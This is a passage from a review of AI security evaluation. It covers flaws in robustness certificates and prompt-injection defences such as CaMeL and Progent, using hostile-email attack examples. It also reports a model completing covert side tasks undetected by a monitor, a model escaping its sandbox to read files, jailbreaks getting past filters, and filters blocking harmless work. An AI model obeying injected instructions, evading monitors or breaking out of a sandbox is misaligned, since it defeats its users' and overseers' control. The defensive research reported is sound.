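Benchmarks avoid this problem because the testers know the right labels and count only correct answers, but a system in use doesn't have those labels. LipNeXt mislabels 43% of ImageNet pictures when trained for a length of 36/255, and a user who sees a certificate cannot tell whether the label is one of those mistakes. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require access to the right answer when the model runs, which no current method comes close to providing.

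The image may also have been altered before it reached the system. Suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a stop sign, and the system labels the result "speed limit" with a certified distance of 0.5. Cullen and colleagues stress that the certificate does not show whether an attack took place. It does guarantee that every image within 0.5 of the altered one gets the label "speed limit". If the attacker changed the photograph by less than that, the system would have mislabelled the original too, so an attack that changed the label must have altered the photograph by more than 0.5.

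A missing certificate may therefore be the more useful signal. Cullen and colleagues argue that it is the only reliable information a user can currently act on, for example by sending the image to a person. This would produce many false alarms, because current networks fail to certify a large share of ordinary images.

### The certified region may not match the threat

The certified distances are small. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each pixel value by 0.65 of the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. Cullen and colleagues say that many certificates are too small to rule out changes that nobody would notice.

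The number is also hard to interpret without knowing the data. A distance of 2 might cover every image in one collection, but in another it might be shorter than the gap between any two images. Cullen and colleagues want researchers to report this context and to test certificates on data that resemble real uses, not only on the standard collections.

Attackers can also choose a kind of change that the certificate does not cover. A slight rotation leaves a picture looking much the same, but it can alter almost every pixel value by a large amount, which puts it far outside a small Euclidean limit. Cullen and colleagues suggest designing certificates for the expected threat, or combining several that cover different changes. Each additional certificate takes more computation, and someone still has to decide which changes matter.

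### Errors in proofs and programs

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) presented exact certificates as an advantage of their method, GloRo, over smoothing, which can be expected to issue a few false certificates on a large test set. GloRo relies on Lipschitz bounds.

GloRo's program nevertheless issued many more false certificates. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to make it do so.

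The first concerned networks with small weights. Halving every weight in one layer and doubling every weight in the next leaves the network's real sensitivity essentially unchanged. Tobler and colleagues did this repeatedly to an ordinary, undefended digit classifier. A bug made the program calculate a Lipschitz bound that was far too small, and it reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% for perturbations of length up to 1.58. They then found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 test digits, all of which the program had certified. The classifier's true robust accuracy was therefore at most about 13%.

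A second bug made the program certify any answer in which all the scores were equal, at any distance, even though a tiny change could break the tie. An attacker with white-box access could find an input with all scores at zero by following the gradient. Tobler and colleagues did so for classifiers of digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs.

The third problem was rounding. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of digits. For extremely small weights, the program rounded the Lipschitz constant down to zero, which would mean the output never changes.

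GloRo also had a weakness in its method. It used power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a layer's weights, to estimate how much each layer can stretch a change in its input. Brau and colleagues explain that the estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes it too small. An estimate of half the true value doubles the certified distance. Other methods approach the value from above, so stopping early makes the certified distance smaller than necessary but keeps the certificate valid.

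Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The replacement calculates with exact fractions, and the checked proof rules out all three problems. However, it handles only simple networks with fully connected layers and ReLUs, and some separate floating-point issues remain. Tobler and colleagues estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it.

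Other tools have had similar trouble. Le and Cao cite a set of test problems, designed to expose floating-point errors, on which verification tools gave the wrong verdict 3% of the time. They also report that in the 2025 competition the same verification could give different results on different hardware. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with low-precision arithmetic and approximate updates, and corrected the accumulated error after each pass through the data. Brau and colleagues warn that the network's Lipschitz limit then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process, although they report no false certificates from LipNeXt.

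A written proof can also have gaps. Dhar and colleagues show that one HyCAS block can at most double a change in its input, then state the same limit for a whole network of stacked blocks. But the limits multiply when blocks are stacked, so the limit for two blocks is a factor of four. Unless something else limits the growth, the distances in their Lipschitz certificate are too large.

Attacks can reveal such mistakes, as they did with the false privacy claim described earlier, so developers should still attack networks they have certified.

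### Scores that vary between training runs

Certified scores can also be unreliable evidence that one training method is better than another. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices during training. Their average accuracy was 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points.

They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images for each network, giving it five minutes per image to prove that changes of up to 0.007 per value could not alter the label. It proved this for an average of 54.3% of a network's images. The standard deviation across networks was 28.9 points, and the best and worst networks were 83 points apart.

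| Images | Limit per value | Average certified | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Handwritten digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Handwritten digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Frost on Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Frost on Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The last two rows are for networks that detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. Le and Cao compared these variations with the largest gains claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, including the one on LipNeXt. The gains ranged from about 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals.

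The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way. Such networks are hard to verify, so small differences may decide whether a proof finishes in five minutes. The 11 papers mostly concern methods designed to make certification easier, and De Palma's results suggest that these methods can give much more stable results. Over six runs at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the student's certified accuracy was 64.43% (95% confidence interval ± 0.24 points), compared with 63.51% (± 0.25) for the same method without the teacher. A gain of less than one point can therefore be real, and readers can check it against the confidence intervals.

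Le and Cao also tested whether a lucky network stays lucky on new images by splitting each set of 100 images in half and comparing the scores. The correlation between the halves was at least 0.97 for digits but as low as 0.31 for Mars images. With only 50 images in each half, chance could account for much of that disagreement.

A certificate for a particular network and image still holds. A developer who plans to use one network can verify it, regardless of what training with other seeds would have produced. Le and Cao object that picking the best of many seeds amounts to tuning on the test set, which makes the winning score too high. Testing the chosen network on new images would correct this.

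### Whether certificates give false security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. Their first concern is the language, because a manager who hears that a model has a certified guarantee against adversarial examples may see no need for monitoring, access controls or further testing. The certificate covers only small changes of one kind, made to inputs whose correct labels nobody has confirmed. If the manager believes it covers more, an attacker can exploit that mistake.

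Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers directly. An attacker who sees a certified distance of 0.3 knows that no smaller change will work, and can save effort by starting the search beyond 0.3. The researchers therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

One reply they discuss is that a partial improvement is still an improvement. Within its scope, a correct proof also rules out successful attacks, whatever methods or computers attackers develop later. Most of the image defences described earlier failed as soon as someone attacked them properly. GloRo's false certificates, by contrast, came from faults in the calculation, not from an attack that defeated a sound proof. On this view, an attacker who learns the certified distance mainly learns that the defence works up to that distance.

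Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection has value, but argue that people may respond to it by neglecting other defences, which could leave the whole system less safe. They offer no experiment that tests this claim about how organisations behave, though they cite privacy research on how explanations of a guarantee affect users' confidence. The disagreement is therefore less about the mathematics than about whether buyers will understand it. Publishing each certificate with the images, kind of change and distance it covers, and its chance of error, would meet part of the objection.

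### Verified networks in use

In 2025 Cullen and colleagues wrote that research projects on certification had remained at low technology readiness levels, a scale engineers use to rate how close an invention is to practical use. Le and Cao cite studies that verified networks for driving, medical imaging, aircraft maintenance and power grids, but these studies do not show that anyone relies on the networks.

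Small control networks are among the most promising candidates for verification. Katz and colleagues verified prototype collision-avoidance networks for drones, whose inputs are a few physical quantities, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft. An engineer can state a rule in those terms, for example that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A verifier can then check the rule over a range of distances and speeds. Proving such a rule comes much closer to what the engineer wants than a proof about tiny changes to a particular photograph.

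Even then, the proof covers only the network's output, not the whole flight. The sensors may supply a wrong distance, or the rule may leave out a dangerous case.

Cullen and colleagues recommend following the example of OpenDP to bring certificates into wider use. OpenDP is an open-source privacy library whose developers check proofs and code together and design for particular applications. Cebere and colleagues found no violations in it. A similar shared library for robustness would let outsiders audit the programs and compare methods under the same conditions.

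### Certificates for language models

Certificates for text cover only narrow changes. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method that certifies, in one run, that a classifier's answer will stay the same under any change of up to a stated number of edits. It uses a version of Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Such a certificate can cover a few misspellings used to disguise spam, but rewriting the message in new words will usually exceed the limit, even if the meaning stays the same.

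Current language models are transformers, and Brau and colleagues consider the bounded substitutes for attention better suited to making training stable than to certification.

Ghitu and Wicker's certificates for agents' tool calls cover changes to at most 0.5% of the fine-tuning data, but they do not limit what an attacker can achieve through the prompt. Jailbreaks and prompt injections can use any wording and be any length, so certificates that assume a limit on edits or poisoned data do not cover them.

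## Guarantees from the system around the model

Certificates for text cover only a few edits, and attackers have got past most of the prompts, filters and training methods meant to stop prompt injection. Some designers therefore assume that an attacker can make the model produce any output. They limit the damage with ordinary software placed between the model and its tools.

### A hostile email and a rule

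Suppose a user asks an assistant to go through the morning's emails and send the budget file to Dana, the user's accountant. One email, from a stranger, contains instructions to send the file to the stranger instead. The model follows the instructions and tries to send the stranger the file using its email tool.

The model cannot send anything itself. Its request goes to a small program with one rule, that files may go only to addresses in the user's contacts. The stranger's address isn't in the contacts, so the program blocks the request. The program never reads the email, so nothing written in the email can change how it applies the rule.

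The rule holds for every output the model could produce, so proving it doesn't require analysing the neural network or assuming a limit on the length or wording of the attack.

But the proof covers only what the rule forbids. The stranger could trick the assistant into sending Dana the wrong file, and the program would allow it. The rule is also useless if the assistant can send data out another way, such as through a web browser. In 1972 the computer scientist James Anderson called this kind of program a reference monitor, and required it to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify.

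*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, by Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe Research, compares prompt injection to an older attack on databases, in which attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Engineers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text, rather than by getting better at recognising hostile text. Language models have no grammar that separates instructions from data, so the separation has to come from outside the model.

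### CaMeL

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a plan as a short program, which fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
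2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the email to a "quarantined" language model that has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer, and the privileged model never sees it.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. Bob's address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted.
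5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a set of policies. These might always allow fetching email, but allow sending it only to trusted addresses. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user.

Instructions hidden in the email cannot add a step to the plan, because the privileged model wrote the plan without seeing the email. They can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison proposed a similar pair of models in 2023, but CaMeL's designers pointed out that his version would have sent the message to the attacker's address, whereas the check in CaMeL's last step stops the message from being sent there.

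CaMeL therefore guarantees that it does not use untrusted text to write the plan and that no tagged value reaches a tool unless the policies allow it, provided that the user's request is trustworthy and the interpreter works correctly. The message may still go to the wrong person if the attacker substitutes another trusted address.

With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues, who cite these figures, also report that CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens.

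The plan must specify how to process each tool's output before the tool has run, so the planning model must be given the output's format. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format, and CaMeL's designers had to add it. Developers need to add it only once for each set of tools.

CaMeL can also leak information indirectly, as its designers showed with two working examples. If a plan opens a web page only when a private message contains a certain word, the page's owner can tell from the visit that the word was there, even though the program never sent the message to anyone.

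### Progent's permission rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that is easier to add to an existing agent. Each of its rules names a tool and sets conditions on the tool's inputs. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only if they go to the user. Progent blocks any tool call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent reads anything untrusted. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that a policy P allows, Progent automatically accepts a new policy P′ only when

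A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change to the rules can skip approval only if the new rules allow nothing the old ones blocked. A solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, checks this exactly. An attacker therefore cannot silently widen the agent's permissions.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, which requires more permissions that someone has to approve. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. If the model that writes the rules allows this, the solver detects the extra permission and the approver can refuse it. But Alice's request and the attacker's both reach the agent as text in an email, and the solver can't determine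 whether an added permission is justified.

Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary tasks. In that test the approver accepted every request, to simulate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore measures how well a language model wrote the rules, not how well the approval step works. The rate was 2.5% when the first rules were left unchanged, and zero with careful human review. Only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

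| | CaMeL | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| When the plan is fixed | Before the agent reads untrusted data | Never |
| What the check examines | The tool, its inputs, and where each input came from | The tool and its inputs |
| Who writes the rules | People | A language model, with optional human rules and review |
| Use with an existing agent | Requires rebuilding the agent | Can run as a separate layer |

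### Independent tests

AgentDojo suits systems that plan ahead. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 longer tasks that all require such changes, and that include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a prompt on a checkout page to log in first.

*APEX* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, retested CaMeL and Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), where the agent has access to the attacker's tools as well as the ones it needs. The table combines both sets of results, all of which come from static attack tests.

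| Benchmark and model | Tasks completed: no defence | CaMeL | Progent | Attack success rate: no defence | CaMeL | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.7% | 76.3% | 87.6% | 17.0% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| ASB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.2% | 88.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% | 13.8% | 14.3% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 0% | 1.6% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 6.7% | 37.8% | 0% | 1.7% |

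CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks because it could not change its plan. Its attack success rate of zero there means little, as it would for a classifier that gives every image the same label. Progent can change its rules, but it often assigned the wrong permissions when there were many tools. These mistakes built up over long tasks until Progent had blocked almost every useful tool.

Li and colleagues chose only tasks that need a change of plan, the kind CaMeL handles worst. AgentDojo has very few of these tasks, and nobody knows how common they are in ordinary use. If they made up half of a user's tasks, an agent that completed none of them and 77% of the rest would complete about 38% overall.

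The 13.8% for CaMeL on ASB contradicts its guarantee only if the software failed to enforce the policies used in that test. Otherwise, those policies allowed the attacker's actions, and the system failed even though the guarantee held.

### Adaptive attacks on these defences

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against an attack designed for it. They disguised the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already approved, hoping that the model writing Progent's rules would permit it. They ran the whole study three times.

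| AgentDojo tasks | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, whereas adaptive attacks had defeated most defences inside the model. But the study was small, with one weak open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and eight user tasks in each of the three groups. The office tasks cannot show whether Progent works, because attacks on them failed even without it. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise also made the agent less likely to follow the instructions, so the low figure may partly reflect a weak attack. They did not try a gradient-based attack or one that used only permitted actions.

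The average also hides an increase on the banking tasks. Narisetty and colleagues treat it as noise, although it is larger than the standard deviation of either figure. The increase is weak evidence in either direction because there were three runs and so few successful attacks.

With Progent, the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack in this test fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent made about 15 times as many calls to language models.

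*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, covering ten defences and five models. Another language model rewrote each attack over six rounds, using only feedback on whether earlier versions had worked. These attacks succeeded against agents based on GPT-4o-mini 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% of the time with Progent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

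Adapting the attacks helped more in the *APEX* experiments. On a selected part of ASB, the attack success rate against CaMeL rose from 10.75% to 26.25%, while the rate against an undefended agent rose from 41% to 86.25%. CaMeL still stopped most of the attacks, but a defence outside the model can evidently do worse against an adaptive attack than against a static one.

### Someone has to write the rules

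CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain security policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, finds this worrying because he struggles with such policies himself. Sensible defaults would help, but the right rule often depends on the task. For example, an assistant should be able to email a stranger at its user's request, but not because of instructions in an incoming message.

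Having a language model write the rules saves work but introduces mistakes, as Progent's results on AgentDyn show. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that handwritten rules are also prone to error, and that Progent's guarantee depends on the rules being correct and complete.

The system also has to distinguish trusted data from untrusted data. When a user pastes text from a hostile web page into a request, that text gains the user's authority. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that plant false facts, such as who wrote a comment, instead of instructions. Against leading agent defences, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but false data succeeded up to 50% of the time. Choi and colleagues explain that most existing defences separate instructions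 from data, but not trusted data from untrusted data.

### Tasks that depend on untrusted data

Many useful requests require untrusted data to influence what the agent does. A user might ask an assistant to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. Ma and colleagues found that attacks worked best on tasks that left the choice of action to outside text. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, attacks succeeded on 87.5% of these tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two kinds of more precise request.

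Progent largely closed this gap, often by allowing only tools that read data. This stops an attacker from making the agent change anything, but it can also stop the agent from doing what the user wanted.

A narrow permission can sometimes solve the problem. If the assistant can add calendar entries but not invite anyone or attach files, a hostile email can do little more than create a false appointment. A request to do everything on someone else's to-do list has no such natural limit. The usual answer is to ask the user for approval, but people who see many requests tend to accept them without reading. Shi and colleagues tested a careful reviewer and one who approves everything, and most users probably fall somewhere between the two.

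### Harm without a forbidden action

A hostile document can make an assistant write a misleading summary without calling any tool. CaMeL and Progent do not try to prevent this. They also do not protect against jailbreaks in which the harm lies in the text the model gives its own user.

An attacker can also cause harm through actions that the rules permit. If a user asks an agent to book a good hotel, a planted review might persuade it to choose the attacker's. Although such attacks still harm the user, Shi and colleagues left two of them out of their AgentDojo tests, arguing that the problem is not specific to agents because someone who controls the information can mislead a person in the same way.

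### What to prove and what to attack

The interpreter or permission checker that enforces the rules is ordinary software, so engineers can try to prove that it blocks every forbidden call, whatever the model outputs. An attack that broke a stated rule would expose a mistake in the proof or the code, just as audits have exposed such mistakes in differential privacy.

Attack tests are well suited to checking what the proof assumes. Testers can look for harmful actions that the rules allow, data with the wrong trust label, routes that bypass the checker, and indirect leaks. They should also attack the approval step by trying to get real users to accept a harmful request. They still have to measure separately how many ordinary tasks the agent completes.

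## How developers and regulators use attack tests

Developers use attack tests to help decide whether to release a model, who may use it and what safeguards it needs. They publish many of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. European law now requires such tests for the most capable models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how a release can depend on test results. The two are the same model with different safeguards. The model did so well on hacking tests that Anthropic gave the public only Fable 5.1, which has extra filters, and reserved Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers. In Fable 5.1, a small program reads the model's internal activations during every conversation and passes anything that looks related to hacking to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. If a request is blocked, an older model,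 Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

### Tracing one claim

The card describes the new model as Anthropic's "most robust model to date" on a prompt injection benchmark. The security company Gray Swan built the benchmark with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. In each of its 37 scenarios, an attacker plants text meant to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or deleting files.

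| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the attacks? | Participants in Gray Swan's public contests, who were attacking other models |
| How long did they work on Fable 5.1? | No time at all, because Gray Swan replayed 1,804 existing attacks |
| What defences were switched on? | The usual filters and the fallback to Opus 4.8, but no special protection against prompt injection |
| What did the test find? | Fable 5.1 resisted the attacks better than the earlier Claude models in the comparison |
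| What did Anthropic conclude? | This is its most robust model so far on this benchmark |

This is a static attack test, but a fairly demanding one, because Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models. The card gives a reason to expect models to do worse against an adaptive attack. Models that contestants attacked directly usually do worse on the benchmark, because many of the attacks fit them closely. Anthropic leaves those models out to keep the comparison fair, so every model compared faced only attacks written for other models.

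The evidence therefore supports the claim as worded, that Fable 5.1 resists known attacks better than its predecessors. The evidence does not show how the model would do against someone who spent a week attacking it, or against Kurakin and colleagues' teams of AI agents.

The result also depends on which system was tested. In some scenarios the hacking filter triggered and Opus 4.8 answered instead. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that every successful attack in the card's own attack tests was on the fallback model. If so, Fable 5.1 alone might have scored better, but customers use the product with its filter and fallback. The card's summary attributes the result to Mythos 5.1, although Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1, which has stricter filters. Comparisons with other companies' models are even less exact, because those models may have had additional safeguards.

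### Claims about misuse and monitoring

The card also says that jailbreaking the hacking safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". The filters blocked the model's work throughout Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8. That conclusion holds for people who ask openly, but the safety of the public release depends on how hard the filters are to evade, because someone with a working jailbreak would reach the stronger model behind them. In 250 attempts to exploit known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 245 times without safeguards, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5, another recent model.

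Attack tests also inform Anthropic's decisions about using its models internally. In the LinuxArena test, a model plays the attacker and tries to complete a covert side task while another model monitors it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected 22% of the time when answering directly and 13.9% of the time when allowed to reason first. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had reached 15% in both settings against the weaker monitor in use at the time. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly better at undermining the company's oversight. Testing each model against the monitor in use at the time is the right way to judge this, but the 13.9% result supports the conclusion better than the 22% result does.

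Anthropic ran most of the card's tests itself, but outside evaluators' findings also inform its launch decisions. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive on the weakness of such reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models.

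### What European law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

| Date | What changes |
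|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply to newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

The EU AI Act does not define adversarial testing or set a maximum attack success rate. A code of practice published by the European Commission in July 2025 gives more detail. The code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to check whether attackers could get round their safeguards, for example with jailbreaks, and to match the effort that realistic attackers would make. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified.

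The code concentrates on four risks: loss of control over a model, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer could test thoroughly for all four and still learn little about whether its email assistant follows instructions in messages from strangers.

The code also leaves developers to define how much risk they will accept, and the Fable 5.1 card shows how much judgement that can involve. A version of the model without its usual training to refuse harmful requests ran two simulated influence campaigns and scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range that Anthropic associates with its upper risk tier for manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive, because the targets were simulated people and the model had scored near the top of the scale. Both reasons are sensible, but Anthropic was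 judging its own model against a threshold it had set itself.

### NIST on the limits of defences

In the United States, NIST issues voluntary guidance on these attacks. In the 2025 report, Vassilev and colleagues warn that for many tasks, no known learning algorithm has a security proof that holds regardless of the attacker's computing power, so designing defences is ad hoc and fallible. According to the report, researchers often cannot compare defences because they lack reliable benchmarks and test under different assumptions. Organisations may also have to choose between robustness and accuracy.

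For most attacks on language models, no defence is known to work, so a regulator cannot reasonably require one. It can still require developers to test their defences, publish the results and plan for the defences to fail.

### The case against a security meter

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that benchmark scores cannot tell a developer whether an AI system is secure. The institute compares AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on buffer overflows (a common memory error) and penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a finished system. It says most security people are still talking about prompt injection and AI red teaming.

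A published benchmark can end up in training data, so a high score on it may reflect memory instead of ability. The institute also cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, showing that a program could get a nearly perfect score on eight prominent agent benchmarks without completing a single task.

Even a flawless benchmark of a model would not show that the whole system is secure, because security also depends on the training data, the tools, the permissions and the people who approve actions. An agent that can read private messages and send email to anyone is vulnerable because of its design. Someone who reviews the design can see this at once, but a tester who replays 1,000 old attacks and sees them all fail may report that the agent is safe.

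Testing a finished product also finds faults late, when the quickest remedy is to block the particular attack that worked. Over the past 30 years, software engineers have added earlier checks, analysing source code and looking for weaknesses in designs. Companies have compared themselves using the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a catalogue of firms' software security practices. For AI, the institute recommends good assurance processes and cleaner training data. For example, a developer who records where each document came from might keep out poisoned data that would be hard to detect in the finished model.

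The institute's co-founder, Gary McGraw, is well placed to make the comparison. His biography for the Purdue University seminar *No Security Meter for AI* (McGraw, 2026) lists eight books on software security. The security writer Schneier (2026) called the institute's paper a "good report" in *On AI Security*.

### What attacks find that reviews miss

A reviewer can often find a mistake in ordinary software by reading the source code. Nobody can read a model's billions of parameters in the same way, so developers mostly have to run the model to learn how it behaves. A review can confirm that a developer trained a filter carefully, but someone has to attack the filter to find out whether it works.

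Users lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, as Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records. A jailbreak had prompted the controls, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The jailbreak had revealed a real fault and given Anthropic something specific to fix. The models returned around the start of July with a new filter that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", a figure that applies only to that technique.

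The same episode supports one of the institute's complaints. In the system card for those models, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Jailbreaks are a different kind of attack, so the episode doesn't contradict that result, but anyone who treated the score as a measure of overall security would have been misled.

Tests can also turn up problems that nobody was looking for. While an outside partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. A review of the test plan would not have revealed the flaw.

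Process reviews are also an incomplete measure of security, since a list of a company's security activities does not show how many faults remain. The institute accepts this, saying that a process-based approach will "probably" work for AI but that even then there will be no security meter. BSIMM includes penetration testing among its activities, so the history of software security supports adding other checks to attack tests rather than abandoning them.

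OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, recommends attacking the system as customers will use it, with all its filters on, and repeating each attack so that testers can report a success rate instead of a pass or fail. Testers should also send forbidden tool calls straight to the permission checker, to see whether it blocks them without relying on the model. They should list every kind of threat they did not test, because a gap in coverage counts as a finding. If system cards included such a list beside each headline score, readers would be much less likely to mistake the score for a measure of overall security.

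### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones. The pause will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. CyberScoop quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

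He announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the training delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

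A filter that is good enough for one model may be inadequate for a stronger one, so the announcement does not mean that the filters on existing models had failed. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) had said that Fable's safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology allowed the company to offer the model to everyone.

The Firefox results show why a more capable model needs a better filter. Suppose a filter misses 1% of attempts to misuse a model. If the model can exploit 52% of a set of flaws, about 5 in every 1,000 attempts will produce a working exploit. If it can exploit 98%, nearly 10 in 1,000 will, even with the same filter. A more capable model may also produce more damaging exploits, so the filter would need to be better still.

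The pause implies that Anthropic's filters had not improved as fast as its models. A better filter has to stop more attacks without blocking more ordinary users, so stricter settings alone may not be enough. The filters already block some harmless work. paddo reports that the hacking safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by about five points, and that the lost points came from tasks unrelated to hacking.

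Outsiders will find the decision hard to judge because the passage CyberScoop quotes gives neither the attack success rate Anthropic measured nor the rate it would accept. The pause is also voluntary, so a competitor with weaker filters could release a similar model. Amodei wants legislation to cover both points. Ortutay reports that he has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for a ban on training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety and security improve to match.
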